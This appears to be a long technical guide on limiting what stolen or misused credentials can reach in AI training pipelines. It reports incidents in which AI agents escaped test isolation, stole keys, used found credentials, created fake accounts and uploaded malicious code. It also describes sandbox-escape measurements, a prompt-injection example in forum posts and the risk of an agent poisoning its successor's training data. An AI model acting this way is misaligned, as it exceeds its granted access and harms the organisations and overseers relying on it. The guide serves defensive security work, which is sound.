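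Even after the shared credential was removed, some requests couldn't be traced to a particular job. The rebuilt server answered some requests without any login, and on 9 July it issued agents anonymous tokens that were valid for a year. Anonymous access works like a shared account, because nobody can revoke it for just one user. The 6 July changes did have some effect, since the agents tried and failed to turn these tokens into administrator access.

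On 13 July, agents used another unknown flaw to run code on the server and steal its signing key, which let them create administrator tokens. Six days later, agents running on a different unreleased model in a separate test found a copy of the key that the earlier agents had left in a part of the server anyone could read. The key still worked because OpenAI had not yet discovered the theft and so had not replaced it.

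The later agents also stole tokens from a compromised machine and used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secrets store, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A little over an hour later, they used a known operating system flaw to take control of the machine under the server, then gained administrator rights over a cluster. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face and the incident didn't affect customer data. As in the theft of the 136 keys, one path to a central store gave the agents credentials for many unrelated systems.

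An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found, but Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack on its own systems. Simon Willison, a software developer, reconstructed these events from a conference talk by OpenAI.

OpenAI then removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and took the package server out of the research environment. It now requires high-risk jobs to run inside virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network restrictions that the jobs can't change. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services those jobs can still reach.

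Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls OpenAI's original setup a classic failure of isolation. OpenAI had separated the agents from one another, but they could all reach the same component, which had network access. OpenAI emphasizes unknown flaws and the agents' unexpected coordination. Both explanations fit the events of July, but Horatau's better explains why repairing the server failed, since any further flaw in it could give the agents another way out.

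### Fireworks and the keys its customers had given it

Fireworks AI runs open models for other companies and has more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. In a second breach on 24 October, intruders reached its development machines through the cloud provider hosting them, then ran their own program on those machines. The provider had been attacked the day before. Fireworks told customers about the second breach on 9 November, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

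Fireworks says the intruders obtained account and billing information and, for a limited number of accounts, secrets, datasets and unfinished models. It says that it found no effect on its main products for running and training models, and that it doesn't store payment card numbers. It attributes the attacks to a group that steals access to language models to sell it. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) notes that this attribution is the company's own claim.

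Uber's breach notices, which concern drivers' licence details, list about 7,870 people in three US states. Uber hasn't given a total and says it has found no misuse of the data so far. Published summaries differ on where the data was. According to David's *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026), the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, without triggering Uber's alerts. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* says the stolen credentials opened Uber's account with Fireworks.

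The location determines who could have narrowed the access. If Uber ran the environment, it could have accepted the credential only from Fireworks' own network addresses and limited it to the records needed for each job. If the data was in an account on Fireworks' systems, Uber would have had to rely largely on Fireworks' controls, and its main protection would have been to send less data.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had issued Fireworks a key, apparently for data access, to a storage location containing records of its coding agents' actions. David reports that these records included credentials nobody had removed. Those credentials led to a tampered version of a Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace. Finding and removing the credentials before sharing the records would have prevented this tampering, even if the key had still been stolen from Fireworks.

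Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to classify customers' AI conversations and to run open models. Arghire (2026) reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* that the attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and that most of the transcripts were unattributable. Data that can't be traced to anyone does less harm when it leaks, although a person's messages may still reveal who they are.

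*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks told Notion about the incident on 2 November, nearly four weeks after discovering the first breach. On 6 November, Fireworks warned Notion that attackers might have accessed customer data. Notion had already cut its connection to Fireworks after the first message and deleted the data it kept there. Keys given to a supplier should expire automatically, because a customer won't know to revoke them until it hears about a theft.

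All three customers trace their losses to Fireworks, but matching each loss to one of the two breaches takes some guesswork. Uber's mention of stolen internal credentials fits the breach that Fireworks found on 6 October. Fireworks says the second breach exposed more customer data, which means its development machines either held customer data or had access to it. A separate development environment with no customer data would have made the second breach much less serious for customers.

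### What segmentation would and would not have limited

Segmentation would have helped most by limiting the spread from one system to many. If Hugging Face had used a separate connector credential for each cluster, stealing one would have given the agents administrator rights on only one cluster. Storing fewer keys in each secret would have reduced the number exposed, and a key limited to particular records might have kept the agents from reaching the credentials in Cursor's data.

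Credential segmentation wouldn't have kept the agents out, because they left OpenAI's test environment and entered Hugging Face's workers through software flaws, which segmentation doesn't fix. It also can't protect data that a compromised program needs for its work. Fireworks had to read Notion's transcripts to classify them, so even a credential limited to that job would have exposed the transcripts Fireworks was processing.

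Some of the flaws were in the software that enforced the boundaries. One let an ordinary account on OpenAI's package server gain administrator rights, and another let agents escape from a container, which is meant to isolate a program from the rest of its machine. If ten accounts depend on the same flawed server or operating system, an attacker who exploits the flaw may get all ten. Separate accounts give more protection when different software checks each boundary, for example when a firewall outside the machine also limits where the program can connect. OpenAI now wants several independent controls for each security objective.

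The agents' persistence makes it harder to estimate how much any one change would have prevented. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions. Delinea counts only 271 in the phases that reached the internal systems, and says most of the total failed. When a safeguard blocked their first approach to the workers, the agents switched to one it didn't cover. Without the connector credential, they could still have tried the rest of the 136 keys. The last column of the credentials table is therefore best read as the minimum the agents would have gained.

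## Testing what a stolen credential can reach

A developer can test what a stolen credential would reach in its own pipeline by giving a tester one working credential and recording everything the tester manages to open. The developer should first write down what the credential ought to open, because any difference between that list and the results means that the design, or somebody's understanding of it, is wrong.

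### Predicting reach, then trying it

The prediction should come from current permissions, because an architecture diagram probably leaves out changes such as a role somebody widened to get a job running. A script can export the permissions from the cloud provider, the cluster, the secrets store and the code host, build the reach graph and list everything each account can reach. The exports miss some edges, so the script also needs the results of a credential scan and a list of which programs share a machine.

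The tester then starts with the access a thief would have. For the parser, the tester first opens a command line inside its running container, because a thief who exploits a bug there gets the surrounding files and network connections as well as the token. The tester then tries the token alone from an outside computer, as a thief who found it in an old log would.

The pipeline's owner should agree in writing on which accounts the test covers, when it runs and who can stop it. Each dataset gets a marker file, so the tester can prove access without opening anyone's conversations. The on-call staff shouldn't know the date, since the test also checks whether they notice.

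The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, describes a similar test of its own research platform in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several AI models to attack a staging copy of the platform with the same defences but no real data. The simulated attacker began with an ordinary researcher's access to a virtual machine and tried to gain permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

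A coding agent that only read the source code produced the most findings rated "high" or "critical". Many were less serious than the agent claimed, or impossible to exploit, and senior engineers spent so long sorting them that this method took the most work, despite being the easiest to start. Two other methods tested the live system, one using an agent alone and the other using a model whose every action a security researcher approved. Both found a five-step chain that let an ordinary user open other users' work and data. AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the chain for under £150.

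An AI agent that runs these tests also needs firm limits. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a different exercise in July 2026, where agents had open internet access and some safety filters were switched off. In 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. A reach test seldom needs internet access, so a firewall that the agent can't change should block it.

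The next step is to compare the test result with the graph's prediction. In the six-program example, the parser should reach only the web crawl, worth 1. If the tester finds the training credential in a shared folder and reaches 27, the graph was missing an edge. Somebody should find out why before removing the credential, since the same oversight may have hidden other edges. If the graph predicts access that the tester never gains, the edge should stay until somebody can name the control that blocks it, because the tester may have run out of time.

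One unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety. If an agent has a 40% chance of finding a particular path in one run, five independent runs have a 92% chance of finding it at least once. Runs of the same model probably aren't independent, because they tend to overlook the same things. Using several models helps, and AISI found that they had different strengths.

Once staff have removed an unexpected path, the tester repeats the same steps to confirm that they fail, and saves them as a script. The reach calculation and all the saved scripts should run again after every change to accounts, permissions or shared software. A tester should also do a new search after larger changes and after the release of a much stronger model, which may find a path that earlier models missed even if the pipeline hasn't changed.

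### Findings that should fail a design

Four findings should fail a design even if its expected loss looks low.

| Finding | How to look for it |
|---|---|
| One credential works in several environments | Try each test credential in production, and each production credential in test |
| A low-sensitivity account can read secrets or create privileged jobs | List every account with either power and check its labels |
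| An account can widen its own permissions | Using the account, try to edit its role, join a group or approve its own request |
| An account holds permissions that it hasn't used for months | Compare its permissions with the access log |

A credential that works in both test and production removes the boundary between them, as the shared connector credential did for Hugging Face's clusters. This is usually the easiest of the four to fix, because the administrator only has to issue a second credential.

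The power to create privileged jobs can be hard to recognise. In one attack that Hawkins describes, stolen credentials had administrative rights over SageMaker, Amazon's training platform. The attacker could attach a startup script to a notebook machine, and when the machine restarted, the script ran with full control of it. In another, the attacker found a code-hosting token on a shared drive and used it to change a project file, which the training machine then fetched and ran. An account that can edit a privileged job's code can therefore do nearly as much as one that can create such a job.

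If an account can widen its own permissions, what it can reach now is a poor guide to what it could reach later. Some account has to administer permissions, but it should run no pipeline jobs, and a second person should approve its changes.

Ninety days without use is a sensible starting threshold for treating a permission as unused, provided the access log goes back further than that. Permissions for emergency accounts and yearly audits will look unused by this test, so an owner should be able to keep one by giving a written reason.

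### Watching each account separately

Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, points out in its analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion that commands from a hijacked worker may look like the activity of a legitimate service account. The defender has to notice that the account is behaving oddly, which is much easier if it normally does only a few things.

Suppose the parser has its own account and makes one unexpected read a year by mistake. If the yearly chance of theft is 10% and each theft triggers one alert, about one alert in 11 comes from a real theft, and staff can investigate every alert. Now suppose all six programs share an account, and ordinary research produces five unfamiliar reads a day, or 1,825 a year. The yearly chance of theft is then 14.4%, so only about one alert in 12,700 comes from a real theft, and staff will soon stop investigating them.

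Elastic lists several rules that suit narrow accounts. Some raise an alert when a long-lived key is used from a new address, when one token is used from several addresses, or when someone reads many cluster secrets quickly. Others detect refused requests, which a thief exploring with a narrow account will soon trigger but one with a very broad account may never trigger. Elastic chose these rules after the intrusion and doesn't claim complete coverage, so the list doesn't prove that the rules would have stopped it.

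In the AISI cloud exercise, a more direct test, one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected network traffic.

None of this catches a thief who reads only what the account normally reads, from the machine it normally uses. Volume alerts can help. The training job in the earlier rate-limit example reads about half a terabyte a day from a mix of 24 terabytes. If the alert is set at one terabyte a day, a thief who stays below it can copy about half a terabyte a day on top of the job's own reads. Copying everything would then take roughly seven weeks, slightly longer than the run.

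Model weights are too small for monitoring the total volume of data read to reveal theft. An evaluation account that loads eight 64-gigabyte checkpoints a day reads 512 gigabytes, so one stolen copy adds only an eighth. Counting reads of each file and comparing them with the job scheduler's records works better. If a checkpoint was read twice but evaluated once, the extra read is worth investigating.

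A decoy credential is a realistic key that no program uses and opens nothing. Any attempt to use it raises an alert. Decoys should work well against thieves like the React2Keys attacker, whose software tested the most valuable-looking secrets first. They also work better next to a few real keys than next to many. If a parser can read one real key and two decoys, a thief choosing at random has a two-thirds chance of trying a decoy first. If Hugging Face had added five decoys to its secret with 136 keys, a thief who tried ten at random would have had only a 31% chance of touching one. Credential scanners and curious engineers will trigger some false alarms.

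Detection also depends on logs that the watched account can't alter. A thief who controls a job can make it print anything, so the storage service's access log is more reliable than the job's own output. This log should go to a separate store where pipeline accounts have no permissions and nobody can delete an entry before a set date. A sudden drop in entries to a busy log should also raise an alert. The monitoring system's own credentials should be kept out of the general secrets store, where agents at OpenAI found some.

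Someone also has to read the logs. RAND's lifecycle table includes logging and security testing in every phase, but runtime monitoring and anomaly detection only in deployment and operation. Training happens in the development phase, so a developer that followed the table literally might record everything its pipeline did without anyone monitoring it.

### A hardened network with nobody defending it

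On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, which belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger controls than the one AISI used in April and no deliberately planted way in.

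Drawing on the technical report, Zorz (2026) writes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the company's Windows accounts and machines are in three separate groups, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and protective software runs on the machines. Each model started on a machine with a network connection but no login to any of the three groups. The model had to recover the research administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that can be enough to log in to Windows systems.

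Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours, longer than the title suggests, and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July break-in, failed every time. The successful models devised experiments to test their ideas about the hardened services and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier networks.

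A router setup error made the start easier than AISI intended. A model could disguise its connections as internal ones and reach the protected services and login servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. A reach test should find this kind of gap, where the live router doesn't enforce a boundary that the network's expert designers and reviewers expected.

The result doesn't show that a model can compromise an actively defended network, because Zero Energy had no security team and no incident response, human or automated. Its Windows machines lacked the latest patches, and for technical reasons AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials. The models' safeguards were also off. The network differed from most training pipelines too, since it was small, had no real users and used no cloud identity services. Some of these differences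 could make a real network easier to attack. For example, Zero Energy had none of the forgotten systems that accumulate in a working company. Zorz also notes that better tools, larger budgets or human guidance might have improved the models' results.

Even with these limits, the price of an attempt changes which paths are worth closing. An attacker profits on average from trying a path if the chance of success multiplied by the prize exceeds the cost. At $168 an attempt, a path with a 1% chance of success is worth trying for any prize above $16,800. If the same attempt took a human team $20,000 of work, the prize would have to exceed $2 million. It is therefore no longer reasonable to leave a five-step path open on the grounds that trying it would be too much work for an attacker.

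Evidence from real attacks is starting to support this. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). None of the weaknesses involved were new. Earlier that month, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a vast scale, as quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

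### A revocation drill

Zero Energy had nobody to interrupt the models, but a developer with a security team can use a revocation drill to measure how quickly it would interrupt a thief. A tester takes a credential at a time that only the tester and a supervisor know, and the supervisor records when staff complete each step. The times in this example are invented.

| Step | Complete when | Time since theft |
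|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone declares an incident | 25 minutes |
| Identify the account | Staff can name the account and the machine | 35 minutes |
| Revoke | The stolen credential stops working | 40 minutes |
| Confirm that derived tokens are dead | Every token the tester obtained stops working | 95 minutes |
| Check data | Staff have traced everything written since the theft | 5 hours |
| Restore | Jobs are running from a trusted snapshot | 9 hours |

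Drills must measure response time from the moment the credential is stolen. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, and AISI reports that it contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovery. That is a useful benchmark for the steps after detection, but it excludes the time the agents were active before anyone noticed. If staff in a drill haven't noticed the tester after a few hours, the supervisor should record the failure and tell them, so that they can still practise the remaining steps.

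In the example, the thief keeps some access for 55 minutes after staff revoke the stolen credential. At minute 35, the tester had used it to obtain a one-hour token for a second account, and cutting off the first account didn't affect that token. By the time the token expires at minute 95, a thief copying 20 megabytes a second could have taken 114 gigabytes. That is about 0.5% of the training mix, but enough to include a 64-gigabyte model. To confirm that derived tokens no longer work, the tester keeps every token obtained during the drill and retries each one until the service refuses it. If any still work, staff have to cut off the accounts they belong to as well.

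A separate drill should cover theft of the signing key. After staff withdraw the old public key, the tester presents a token signed with the old private key to each service, and every service should refuse it. This drill affects every job, so staff should run it on a test system first.

Staff should check the data from the moment of the theft, or from the day the credential was issued if nobody knows when the theft happened. They list every file the account has written since then, find the jobs that read those files, and list what those jobs wrote. To test this tracing, the tester can plant harmless marked documents early in the drill and let a cleaning job copy some of them onward. Staff pass only if they find all the marked documents, including the copies.

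To restore the data, staff go back to a snapshot from before the theft and check it against fingerprints stored where the account couldn't write. If a training run has already read suspect data, they also have to roll back its weights. Suppose a thief alters the cleaned text on day 20 of a 47-day run and staff notice on day 26. They have to resume the run from a checkpoint saved before the alteration, losing at least six days of training. If the cleaned text has only weekly snapshots, the newest trusted one may date from day 14, and staff will have to repeat the cleaning done since then. During the drill, the tester should also try to overwrite a disposable snapshot with the stolen credential. If that works, staff can't trust any snapshot the account could reach.

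## Moving a production task from a person to an automated system

Suppose a researcher wants to add mathematics forum posts to the training mix. A data engineer logs in with a password and a code from a phone, reads the request, opens a sample of the posts and checks their licence. After a colleague approves, the engineer copies the posts from a holding area into the cleaned store and adds them to the list of sources that the mixing job reads. This takes about forty minutes, and a program could do most of it in one minute. But the engineer also protects the pipeline in ways that aren't written in any job description, and automating the task can remove these protections without anyone deciding to remove them.

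### What the operator supplied besides labour

| What the operator supplied | With a fixed script | With an AI agent | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second login factor | Gone | Gone | Workload identity, plus a person's login for the riskiest steps |
| Judgement about odd requests | Gone, apart from rules written in advance | Partly kept, but open to manipulation | A list of what the program may admit, with a person deciding the rest |
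| Slowness | Gone | Mostly gone | A daily limit and a waiting period |
| A colleague's approval | Gone if one account can do every step | May seem to remain if another agent approves | An approver that the requesting program can't influence |

A phone code helps because a thief who has copied the password doesn't have the phone. A program has no phone, and if a team stores the secret that generates the codes next to the password, a thief who can read one can read both, so the login has only one factor again. Workload identity is a better replacement because it needs no stored secret. The pipeline could still require a person to log in with a phone or hardware key before it admits user conversations.

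An engineer who has admitted fifty datasets will probably notice a request from someone outside the project, or a licence file newer than the posts it covers. A script checks only for problems its author anticipated. A script that accepts any dataset with a permissive licence will accept one whose uploader falsely listed such a licence. However, nobody can persuade a script to make an exception. An AI agent may well recognise that a request is odd, but a plausible explanation inside the dataset may persuade it otherwise.

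A slow process limits how much damage a mistake can do before someone notices. An engineer who takes forty minutes per dataset can admit 12 in a working day, while a program that takes one minute can admit 1,440 in 24 hours. After a mistake, staff may have to trace and remove all of them. Limiting the program to 20 datasets a day and keeping each one in the holding area for 24 hours would restore most of the lost protection. Neither measure should delay research much, because a training mix takes weeks to prepare.

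When a person performs a production task, a colleague's approval is a useful check because the colleague has a separate account and no stake in the request. If a developer automates the task by giving a script every permission the task used to need, including the colleague's permission to approve requests, the script can approve its own requests.

### Whose account the agent should use

An agent that takes over this task could use the engineer's account, share one account with all the company's other automation, or have its own account with a named human owner.

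| Identity | Reach | Attribution | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own account | Everything the operator can open | The log names the operator, whoever acted | Locks out the operator too |
| A shared automation account | Everything that any automated task needs | The log names no particular program | Stops every automated task |
| Its own account, with a named owner | What this task needs | The log names the agent, and a register names its owner | Stops only this agent |

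*Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), a guide for security officers by Anthropic's deputy head of information security, places agent identities on a spectrum. At one end is a service account that does one job and belongs to no person. At the other is a person's own login, which suits an employee who is present while the agent works and is responsible for the result. Clinton warns about the middle, where an agent uses someone's identity in systems that the person isn't watching. An agent that admits datasets overnight under an engineer's name is in this middle range, and if it admits a bad dataset, the log will attribute the decision to the engineer, who was asleep at the time.

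A shared account makes actions harder to attribute. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, warns that when unregistered agents use shared keys, other systems may receive only a generic key, so nobody can tell who acted. OpenAI had this problem with the login its research jobs shared. Staff may also hesitate to revoke a shared account during an incident, because that would also stop unrelated work.

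The agent's own account is the best of the three, provided that someone is responsible for it. Clinton wants no human identity attached to a service account, while Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person. A developer can meet both requirements by giving the credential to the agent and recording the agent's owner in a register. The register should also list the agent's model, tools and data sources, whether it may start other agents, and which actions need approval. If the owner leaves, the developer should suspend the agent until someone else accepts responsibility.

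The survey recommends four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. Separating them lets staff cut off an agent without deleting the records that investigators will need. The survey also lists changes that should trigger revocation, including a new model, a new prompt or signs that someone has corrupted the agent's memory. Adding a tool should require new approval, since an agent that staff approved to read a calendar poses a different risk once it can send email.

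An automated system that uses one account can still have a separate identity for each run. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform from the authors' company that gives each running copy of an agent its own certificate and deletes the certificate when the copy stops. The log can then show which run performed each action. However, the platform keeps the agent's files and conversation for the next run, so deleting the certificate wouldn't remove instructions that an attacker had planted in them.

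### How an agent can misuse an account that nobody stole

Someone can misuse a script's account by stealing its credential or subverting its code. An agent can also misuse its own account while the credential is safe and the code is intact, either because text in the data misleads it or because it chooses to.

Norm Hardy described an early version of the first problem in 1988 and called it the confused deputy. A compiler had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging output, and one user entered the billing file's name. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. The compiler was acting with both its own permissions and the user's, and had no way to determine which should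 apply to the file name.

Suppose one of the forum posts contains a sentence telling any AI reviewer that the licence is already cleared and that the neighbouring folder belongs to the same collection. This is a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in content an agent will read. The attacker can't write to the cleaned store, but the agent can. If the agent follows the instruction, the storage service receives a valid request from a valid account.

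Surapani and colleagues identify three ways agents make the old problem harder. An agent's decisions depend on its prompt and vary from run to run, its authority may pass through several people and programs, and the attacker's request arrives inside ordinary content instead of as a command. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox. One message contains a hidden request for a payment, and the agent forwards it to a finance agent without including the original task's read-only restriction. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through.

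To assess an agent, Clinton first asks what untrusted content it reads, meaning anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter. Clinton then asks what the agent can do and on whose behalf, how much harm it could cause, and whether staff can see its actions. Anthropic built an agent to help with security incidents and judged that it read no untrusted content, because its inputs were the company's own logs and internal chat. The same reasoning would be unsafe in a training pipeline, where logs may contain fragments of documents that strangers wrote, and where an agent that admits datasets has to read untrusted text to do its job.

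The safest design separates reading the forum posts from copying the dataset. An agent reads the posts and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the licence code, the language and the number of documents. A script with no language model then checks the form and copies the dataset. An instruction planted in a post might still get the agent to enter the wrong licence, but it can't get the script to copy the neighbouring folder, because the form has no field for choosing a folder.

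Clinton calls a list of permitted network destinations the strongest control against prompt injection, since a misled agent then has nowhere to send stolen data. The list protects well against disclosure, but it doesn't stop a misled agent from admitting a poisoned dataset, because the agent can do that without sending anything outside the company.

The expected-loss formula can include these new risks if p(a) covers misuse as well as theft. In the six-program example, an engineer who handles incoming text might reach the crawl, the licensed text, the conversations and the preference labels, worth 17 in total. A shared automation account would reach all 33, and a narrow account limited to web and licensed text would reach 4. Suppose that each year the agent has a 1% chance of having its credential stolen, a 4% chance of being misled and a 1% chance of misusing its access unprompted, or about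 6% in total. The expected loss is then 1.02 with the engineer's account, 1.98 with the shared account and 0.24 with the narrow account. A script on the narrow account, with only the 1% chance of theft, would have an expected loss of 0.04. The probabilities are invented, but an agent that replaces a script clearly needs narrower permissions, even though its flexibility seems to justify wider ones.

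### What agents do with credentials they find

Anthropic has measured how often its models use access that nobody gave them. It places a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox and records whether the model uses credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

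*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), published later in November, described a test of this kind that Anthropic now runs on new models before release. Each scenario sets a routine task and puts something useful just outside the sandbox. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives further details. The test has more than 1,700 scenarios across 26 flawed sandboxes. Prompts may add urgency or tell the model to search for what it needs, but they never ask or permit it to leave the sandbox. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the weak one, so nothing real is at risk.

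Siren separately measures how often models reach outside, use what they find there, and use it without reasonable justification. The rate of unjustified use, the strictest measure, was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. These newer models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Most of the improvement is therefore in what the models do after they find a gap, and developers should still expect their agents to find gaps regularly.

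When the prompt described the sandbox and its limits, and instructed the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96%. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting flaws and an automatic check on each command. With all three measures, unjustified use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

These rates come from scenarios that Anthropic designed to be tempting and ran without its product safeguards, so an agent in ordinary use should misbehave less often. But Anthropic doesn't fully know why the newer models improved. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

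Evidence from ordinary use is more reassuring. Anthropic found lapses by Mythos 5.1 in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and in these the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue an independent goal. Such lapses can still do harm, and agents that produce ten million completions a year could have up to 1,000 of them.

Mythos 5 has also used found credentials on a real system. Security Affairs' *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* describes a cybersecurity exercise in which the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. A security company's scanner installed the package, which exposed the company's credentials to the model, and the model used them to explore a live database. Throughout, it was still trying to solve the exercise. Anthropic considers such behaviour misaligned but unlikely in ordinary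 use, where nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack.

The most dependable defence is to keep credentials where the agent cannot find them. Clinton says that an agent's environment "should never hold a credential worth stealing". In one of Anthropic's products, the agent sends its requests to a proxy outside the sandbox, and the proxy adds the real credential. Benkovich and Valkov similarly put each secret only in the container that needs it, separate from the agent's container. A proxy prevents the agent from copying a credential, but the agent can still make any request the proxy allows, so the account behind the proxy also needs narrow permissions.

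### Two agents may not be two independent checks

Separation of duties assumes that two principals are unlikely to make the same mistake or commit fraud together. Two agents with separate accounts may run the same model, so text that fools one may also fool the other.

Suppose each of two agents misses 5% of bad datasets. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.25%. Now let s be the chance that a bad dataset hits a weakness they share, and let q be the chance that an agent misses it for some other reason. Both agents miss it with probability

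s + (1 − s)q²

If the shared weakness accounts for 4 of the 5 percentage points, s is 4% and q is about 1%, so both agents miss about 4% of bad datasets. The second agent then catches only a fifth of what the first one misses, instead of 95%. An attacker who looks for the shared weakness makes this worse, because a dataset that gets past one copy of the model has a good chance of getting past every copy.

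A developer can measure this by submitting 200 bad datasets and counting how many get past both agents. The agents in the example would both miss about eight, compared with an average of about 0.5 for independent agents.

A review by a similar model can still be useful. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to check a draft of its August risk report against internal documents. The review began with a note that a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It then made three criticisms, which Anthropic published and called fair. A model may well catch its developer's omissions, but this example doesn't show that it would catch a fault it shares with the system under review.

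The second check on dataset admission should work differently from the first. A script can compare the licence with the supplier's contract and search the dataset for test questions without relying on the agent's opinion. A model from another developer may have different weaknesses, though it probably learned from much of the same web text. A person is slower than either, so they should review the cases where the other checks disagree.

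Separate accounts may belong to the same party. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub during the UK AI Security Institute's July exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. An agent that can create accounts could make a request from one and approve it from another, so neither the requesting agent nor the approving agent should be able to create them.

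Parisel points out that agents can get around a separation of duties in less obvious ways. One is to approve access for others. For example, an agent that can't open user conversations might still admit them to the training mix. Permissions that look harmless separately can also combine. If one agent can add notes to a review file and another reads the file before deciding what to admit, the first can influence the decision without having any right to make it.

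Parisel's method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads. If two agents can exchange messages, the arrows run both ways, because a reply can carry instructions just as a request can. The administrator then looks for three patterns:

- An approver can influence the agent whose access it approves.
- An agent that wants access can influence its approver.
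- A chain of influence connects areas that the company's policy keeps apart.

An approver has to read the request, so the second pattern, taken literally, would rule out every review. Parisel therefore counts influence only between agents whose permissions are far enough apart in the organisation, using a threshold that the security team chooses. The arrows also show only possible influence, whether or not it has occurred. The approver should get the facts that matter from places the requester can't write to. It can read the dataset's fingerprint from the storage service and the licence from the contract database, and check the requester's summary against them.

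Anthropic's incident-response agent shows how permissions can combine without an attacker. The agent could read logs, post in the company's chat and draft documents, but it couldn't change code. In November 2025, Anthropic moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During a later incident, the agent found the cause before any human arrived, then used the chat to ask for a fix from another agent that could write code. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production. Clinton treats this as a success for the controls, which is fair, since the review still took place. But the agent had always been able to reach the codebase through the chat, and a list of its permissions wouldn't have shown this.

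### An agent that can write to its successor's training data

An agent that admits datasets for training helps determine how the next model behaves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists poisoning the training data of future models among eight ways a model might commit sabotage. The causes it considers range from a model consistently pursuing dangerous goals to one making an innocent mistake where the stakes are high. Anthropic was already using Claude Opus 4.6 for a lot of data generation, and also used it in model training, with and without human operators.

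Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible. In August it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to low, citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that senior staff disagreed about the change. The February report says that sabotage would become highly plausible if models routinely did major technical work with very little human oversight. The rating therefore depends partly on the kind of oversight that is lost when an automated system takes over a person's task.

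An agent's write access to its successor's training data is more dangerous than most write access because replacing the agent may not remove the fault. If a script admits bad data, its owner can fix the script and remove the data. But if an agent favours documents that teach a certain behaviour, the next model may learn that behaviour and favour the same documents when it takes over admitting data. A reviewing agent that runs on the new model would then have the same preference. This can happen without any plan if the agent is biased in what it considers good text.

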